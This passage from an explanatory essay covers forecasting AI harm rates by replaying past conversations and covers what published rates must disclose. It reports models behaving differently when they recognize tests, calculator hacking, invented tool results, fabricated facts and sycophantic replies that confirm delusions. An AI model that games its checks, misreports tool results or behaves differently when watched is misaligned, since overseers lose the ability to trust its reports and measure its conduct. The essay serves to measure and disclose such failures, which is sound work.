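2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply, in an environment that resembled ChatGPT's.
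3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking yet.
4. A model with a fixed written prompt for each category graded the replies. The resulting rates were the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders measured GPT-5.4's real traffic, to check how accurate the forecasts had been.

Replayed conversations have an advantage over conventional safety tests because models are less likely to recognize them as tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conversations from conventional tests.

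This matters because models can behave differently in tests, and not always better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied succeeded less often in safety evaluations of AI agents than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent what the test measured changed its results substantially, whether or not the description was accurate, but telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference.

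### Two models, same conversations

Suppose a developer replays the same million conversations with an old model and a new one, and grades every reply.

| | New model's reply is harmful | New model's reply is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's reply is harmful | 30 | 20 |
| Old model's reply is harmless | 5 | 999,945 |

The old model fails 50 times and the new one 35 times, so the rate falls from 5.0 to 3.5 per 100,000. Both models fail in 30 conversations and neither fails in 999,945, so these conversations don't affect the difference. The difference of 15 comes from the other 25 conversations, in which the new model fixes 20 failures and introduces 5.

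If the two models were equally harmful, each of those 25 conversations would be like a coin toss, so the standard error of the difference is √25, or 5, and z is 3.0. This is McNemar's test. If the counts of 50 and 35 had come from two separate samples of a million conversations each, the standard error would have been √85, or 9.2, and z would have been 1.6.

Pairing can save a lot of grading. If the new model introduces one failure for every two that it fixes, the developer needs about 120 failures by the old model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in failures. With separate samples, the developer needs 353.

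Pairing also removes the noise caused by changes in who uses the system. Suppose 20 of the 30 shared failures came from one automated account. If that account left between January and March, a comparison of the two months would show 20 fewer failures even if the models were identical. In the replay, both models answer the account's conversations, so it adds 20 to each count and the difference is still 15. The account does affect the percentage reduction, which is 30% with it and 50% without it.

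The gain in precision depends on how often the two models fail on the same conversations. A model's replies are partly random, and if most failures were one-in-a-thousand accidents on ordinary prompts, the two models would hardly ever fail on the same one. With 50 failures by the old model, 35 by the new one and none in common, z is back to 1.6. A developer can learn how much overlap to expect by replaying the conversations twice with the old model. Even without overlap, replaying gives both models the same mix of users, so a change in that mix can't bias the comparison.

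### What a replay leaves out

Pairing cancels a user's usual level of harm, but not variation in how the new model affects different users. Suppose 15 of the 20 fixed failures came from one account. Among everyone else, the new model fixed five failures and introduced five, for no net change. For a claim about users in general, the developer should still calculate the error by user. The account contributes a deviation of 15, and ten other users contribute 1 each, so the standard error is √(15² + 10), or 15.3, and z falls from 3.0 to 1.0.

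A replay that stops after one reply also can't show how people react to that reply. If the new model refuses a request, the replay counts the refusal as a success, but a real user might rephrase the request until it works. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That result is somewhat reassuring about typical conversations, but it is weak evidence about the few people determined to get around a refusal.

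The old model's replies earlier in each conversation cause a related problem. Someone who asks for the second half of a fraudulent letter may have got the first half from the old model. If the new model would have refused to write the first half, the conversation would never have reached the sampled request.

Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make once they learn what a new model can do. A developer can replay them to test a new model, filter or system prompt, but not an account ban, because a ban's effect depends on whether the person comes back.

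### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's forecasts are only partly paired. OpenAI made the forecast for GPT-5.4 by replaying past GPT-5.2 conversations, but measured the outcome in GPT-5.4's real traffic in March 2026. The error therefore includes changes in traffic and any difference between the simulated environment and the real ChatGPT.

The harassment rates show why the environment matters. The real rate rose from 56.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 63.4 with GPT-5.4, but the replay of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, which looks like a 35% fall from GPT-5.2's real rate. Williams and colleagues also list a simulated rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2, so the simulation understated harassment by both models. The two simulated rates are almost the same, and comparing them gives a result much closer to the real change.

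The researchers used such comparisons between simulated rates to predict whether each real rate would rise or fall. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 categories of failure. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The main alternative to replay was a set of difficult prompts from real use on which earlier models had failed. OpenAI had results on these prompts for nine categories and three model changes, or 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

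Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the paired test uses only the five in which one method was right and the other wrong. The replay was right in all five, which gives a p-value of 0.06. Three of the five concern extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures with any model and so predicted no change. Over all 27 cases, the replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easier to get here because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both methods were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

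Williams and colleagues had hypothesized that the replay would forecast better than that simple assumption. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average, so the result did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The replay scored better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A replay therefore seems most useful when a rate is about to change a lot, though the developer can't know in advance which rates will.

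A few common failures dominate the average score. For fabricated facts, the replay predicted 127 per 100,000, but the real rate was 322, closer to GPT-5.2's old rate of 268. Without that category, the replay would have had a better average than the old rate. But its average would have been far worse if it excluded misstated or invented tool results, which the replay predicted much better than the old rate did.

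The largest error was for calculator hacking. The replay predicted 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been closer. Changes in traffic can't explain an error that large, since they shifted rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Williams and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's real rates with a replay of conversations from its own period, and found that the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. They suspect the problem was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed it.

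### When OpenAI made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests publicly so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

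They then found an error in the code that had made the forecasts from the difficult prompts less accurate. Both this error and the miscopied rate for fabricated facts had favored the replay.

| Version of the analysis | Replay against GPT-5.2's rates | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the real rates | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
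| Corrected, after seeing the real rates | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts from before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, because the team made them without seeing the outcomes. But they show what OpenAI could have predicted with better software, not what it knew when it released the model. The p-value for the final comparison with the difficult prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Williams and colleagues say that the result should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the data after seeing the results.

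### Replaying agents' work

Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses instead. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. A separate model was shown real and simulated versions of the same work and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all. Random guessing would give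 50%.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex tasks, the simulated failure rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also includes forecasts based on replays of internal Codex traffic. These tasks come from OpenAI's own staff, so they don't test how well the method predicts deliberate misuse by outsiders.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

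Outside researchers can replay public conversations but not a developer's private logs. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, modestly better than guessing.

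Sheahan and Carroll included two more models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at about its real rate when given WildChat prompts, which people wrote in 2023 and 2024, before that model existed. A replay can therefore reveal a new model's failures even if the original conversations contain nothing similar.

But calculator hacking is one of six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents' work, and WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large on those six as on the others. This is probably because WildChat's conversations are too short and simple. About 67% of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

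Outsiders also usually can't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's graders rely on. When Williams and colleagues withheld it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Unlike private logs, public prompts let anyone test models from several companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They compared the results for 11 of the models with those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behavior, or that Petri's overall scores largely reflect ordinary failures. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right,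 and warn that GPT-5.4 may favor other OpenAI models.

### Harms too rare to replay

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations would lower that limit. Researchers can also study how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a particular prompt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this with importance sampling, using a less safe version of the model made by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. The analyst samples k replies from this altered model and estimates the original model's probability of harm as

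(1/k) × Σ(h × P_original/P_altered),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and the two P's are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to that reply. Suppose 25 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 500 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful reply then counts as 0.002, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the analyst had sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing any harm at all.

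In the paper's tests, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. These small probabilities matter because a single reply to a request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply when it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and the tests used small open models that don't reason before answering.

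*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. The method estimates the probability p of harm for every test prompt, keeps the ten highest values, and fits a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of the share of prompts at least as risky.

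For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a p of at least 10^−4, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 10^−3. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold step. The threshold is then 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, for the riskiest 0.01% and about 1 in 49 for the riskiest 0.001%. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce a harmful reply about 2% of the time.

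Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For most tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts are sensitive to chance because they depend on only ten prompts. They also rely on people sending the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test, which attackers who adapt to the model would not do.

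### From one prompt to a harm rate

A developer can calculate a deployment's harm rate from the probability of a harmful reply to each prompt only if they know how often people send each prompt. The rate is the sum, over all prompts, of each prompt's share of the traffic multiplied by its probability of a harmful reply.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. One of the requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* is for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering it harmfully, but a 19% chance with the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. If one in 1,000 people making this request used that rewording, the average probability would be about 190 in a million, and nearly all of the harmful answers would come from that rewording.

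Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often models give extremely long replies to artificial prompts. They generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model sometimes changed the result by a factor of up to 100. For one Nvidia model, the probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. They caution that these figures don't estimate how often such long replies would occur in real use.

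In a heavy-tailed log, one user can determine the mix of prompts. Suppose a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply. If 100 people send it once each, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful reply. An automated account that sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The prompt is equally risky each time, so to estimate how often harmful replies will occur, the developer also needs the usage log to see how often users send it and a forecast of whether the automated account will keep running.

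## What must a published harm rate disclose to be checked?

A developer can check its own usage log to see whether one automated account caused most of the harm. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. The claims OpenAI and Anthropic have published differ greatly in how much an outsider can recalculate.

### OpenAI's mental health figures

In its October 2025 statement on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that three kinds of distress each affected 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users and appeared in 0.01% to 0.05% of messages. It also estimated that inadequate replies fell by 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance on the model.

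Nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate these figures, because the statement gives no sample sizes, event counts or exact dates for the production traffic. If OpenAI graded equal numbers of conversations before and after the update, a fall from 20 bad replies to 7 would be a 65% reduction, and so would a fall from 2,000 to 700. If the replies were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 17% to 85% with the smaller counts and from 62% to 68% with the larger ones.

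OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. It added in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless messages, it would produce a rate of 0.01% from a log with no real cases. That is the same as OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI didn't publish its grader's false positive rate or say whether it had corrected its estimates for false positives.

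Readers can check more of OpenAI's test results. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. Chance can't explain a change that large. But OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the result doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

Clinicians who rated replies about mental health found 39% fewer undesired replies from OpenAI's new model than from GPT-4o (n = 677). The 677 replies probably cover both models, because OpenAI's three sample sizes add up to 1,814 and it said clinicians had reviewed "more than 1,800" responses. If half came from each model, a fall from 50% to 30.5% would be highly significant (z = 5.3), but a fall from 10% to 6.1% would not be (z = 1.9). OpenAI published the percentage reduction but not the two rates, so readers can't tell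 which case is closer to the truth.

### Anthropic's disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured how often Anthropic's Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They graded 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. In 0.076% of the conversations, they found severe "reality distortion potential", which includes confirming a user's delusions. In 0.048%, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief.

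These rates are easy to check because they imply about 1,140 and 720 conversations. The Wilson interval for 720 in 1.5 million is 0.045% to 0.052%, the same interval Sharma and colleagues published. The match confirms that they treated the conversations as independent. They found no conversations in which a user had actually adopted a distorted value judgment, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0002% for cases their graders would recognize. They caution that people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

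Grading errors are probably larger than the sampling error. A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe problem. If it missed the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion, the true rate would be about 0.084%, above the 95% interval of 0.072% to 0.081%.

The main grader's severity ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but a grader could do that and still rate many moderate cases as severe. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, of which 1,140 were rated severe and about five times as many moderate. If the grader had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the 1,140 severe ratings would be mistakes.

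The rates also don't show how many people were involved. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analyzed each transcript separately, so the 1,140 conversations could have come from 1,140 people or from far fewer.

### One conversation per person

Another Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), avoided this problem by sampling 1 million conversations and filtering them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Of these, 37,657 asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, in 9% of them (about 3,400 conversations), with a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. No heavy user can dominate this rate, but it describes users more than traffic because the filter removed about 36% of the conversations.

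Publishing several figures also lets readers check whether they are consistent. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. For the overall rate to be 9% too, even allowing for rounding, users can have pushed back in no more than about 11% of conversations. But Anthropic reported pushback in 21% of conversations about relationships and an average of 15% for other subjects. The figures could still be correct if that average counts subjects with few conversations as much as subjects with many.

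Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The test used conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, not new production traffic. Anthropic said it couldn't determine how much of the improvement came from its new training data.

### Counts that don't give a rate

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but readers can't tell how common misuse was without the total number of accounts. They can't calculate the false positive rate either, because most banned users never appealed. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of all bans.

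A count can also depend on whose conversations it includes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a review of conversations that about 50,000 contractors had with Claude while giving feedback on it. A model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. That left 62, so the first number alone would have overstated the suspicious cases by a factor of about 19. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

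### What to publish with a harm rate

These gaps suggest a short list of figures that developers should publish with any harm rate. If they claim a reduction, they should give the figures for both periods.

| Disclosure | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Number of harmful conversations and number graded | The rate and its sampling error |
| Number of distinct users with harmful conversations | How many people were involved |
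| Largest user's share of the harmful conversations | How much the rate depends on one account |
| Effective number of users in the traffic | How much differences between users could matter |
| Time window | Whether a launch, holiday or round of bans affected the rate |
| Excluded traffic | Which conversations the rate leaves out |
| Grader's false positive rate, and preferably its recall | How many flagged conversations are harmless and how many harmful ones it missed |
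| How the developer calculated the error | Whether it treated conversations or users as independent |

Williams and colleagues supplied much of this for the GPT-5 models, but no figures on how concentrated the harm was among users.

The concentration figures can greatly change how much a reader should trust a harm rate. In this invented example, two developers each grade a uniform sample of 2 million conversations.

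| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Harm rate per 100,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Users with harmful conversations | 98 | 9 |
| Most harmful conversations by one user | 2 | 60 |
| Effective number of harmful users | 96 | 2.6 |
| Relative error, treating conversations as independent | 10% | 10% |
| Relative error, calculated by user | 10% | 62% |
| Rate without the largest user | 4.9 | 2.0 |

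The effective number of harmful users comes from applying the usual formula only to harmful conversations. In Report B, one user has 60 harmful conversations and eight others have 5 each, so the number is 100² / (60² + 8 × 5²), or 2.6. If these users send a small share of all traffic, the relative error calculated by user is about one over the square root of this number.

Both reports describe their own logs equally well. But Report A also gives a reasonable idea of how the model behaves with other users, while Report B mostly describes one account. Grader errors could still make either report wrong.

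The wording of the grader's instructions can also affect the harm rate. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor, and recommends giving the model an explicit option to answer that there was nothing notable.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, requires companies to report error rates for their automated moderation, which are different from harm rates. Wei, Zufall and Jia quote the requirement as "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The clause doesn't require companies to report the uncertainty of those figures.

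Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" is too vague and should mean precision (the share of flagged items that really are violations) and recall (the share of violations that are flagged). If 5 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.995% accurate. With precision and recall, readers could estimate the total number of violations. For example, if a filter flags 10,000 conversations with 90% precision and 60% recall, it has caught 9,000 of about 15,000 violations. Dividing 15,000 by the total number of conversations would give a harm rate, if the company published that total.

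These rules have covered more of ChatGPT since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the designation subjects its search function to risk assessments, independent audits, data access and further transparency reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. Auditors might obtain figures that the public reports lack.

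The existing reports mostly count moderation actions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several counted actions and that warnings to users are listed under suspensions, so dividing those counts by traffic wouldn't give a harm rate. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and describes the EU's templates as "not always suitable" for such a service.

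California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Incident reports can give a count of harms but not the total number of conversations, which is needed to calculate a rate.

### The case against disclosing more

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. In an Anthropic pilot, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR studied summaries of Claude conversations. The agreements let Anthropic review the results for accuracy, threats to privacy, confidential business information and information that could help people break its rules.

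All but the last of these concerns apply to harm rates. Even simple percentages can reveal something about one person. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. In a heavy-tailed log, the account that matters most may also be the easiest to recognize, especially if it belongs to a well-known company. Publishing a grader's recall for a narrow category could let an abuser estimate their chance of being caught, and publishing a client's share of traffic could reveal how much the developer depends on that client.

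But the pilot suggests that developers can release a lot despite these concerns. Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the conversation groups it reviewed for each research team, excluding one set of Oxford results that it dropped because of a faulty question. It shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data and failed.

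Anthropic plans to require more users in each group, which would hide more misuse by small numbers of people. Developers could still publish the effective number of harmful users, which shows how concentrated the misuse is without describing any conversations. They could also give the largest user's share as a range, such as 10% to 50%, and report grader errors for broad categories of harm.

The pilot left out business and API customers, so it doesn't show how safely developers could release figures about traffic dominated by a few large clients. For that traffic, a developer could show an independent auditor each client's exact share and publish only whether the harm rate, or a claimed reduction in it, still holds when the auditor excludes the largest client.
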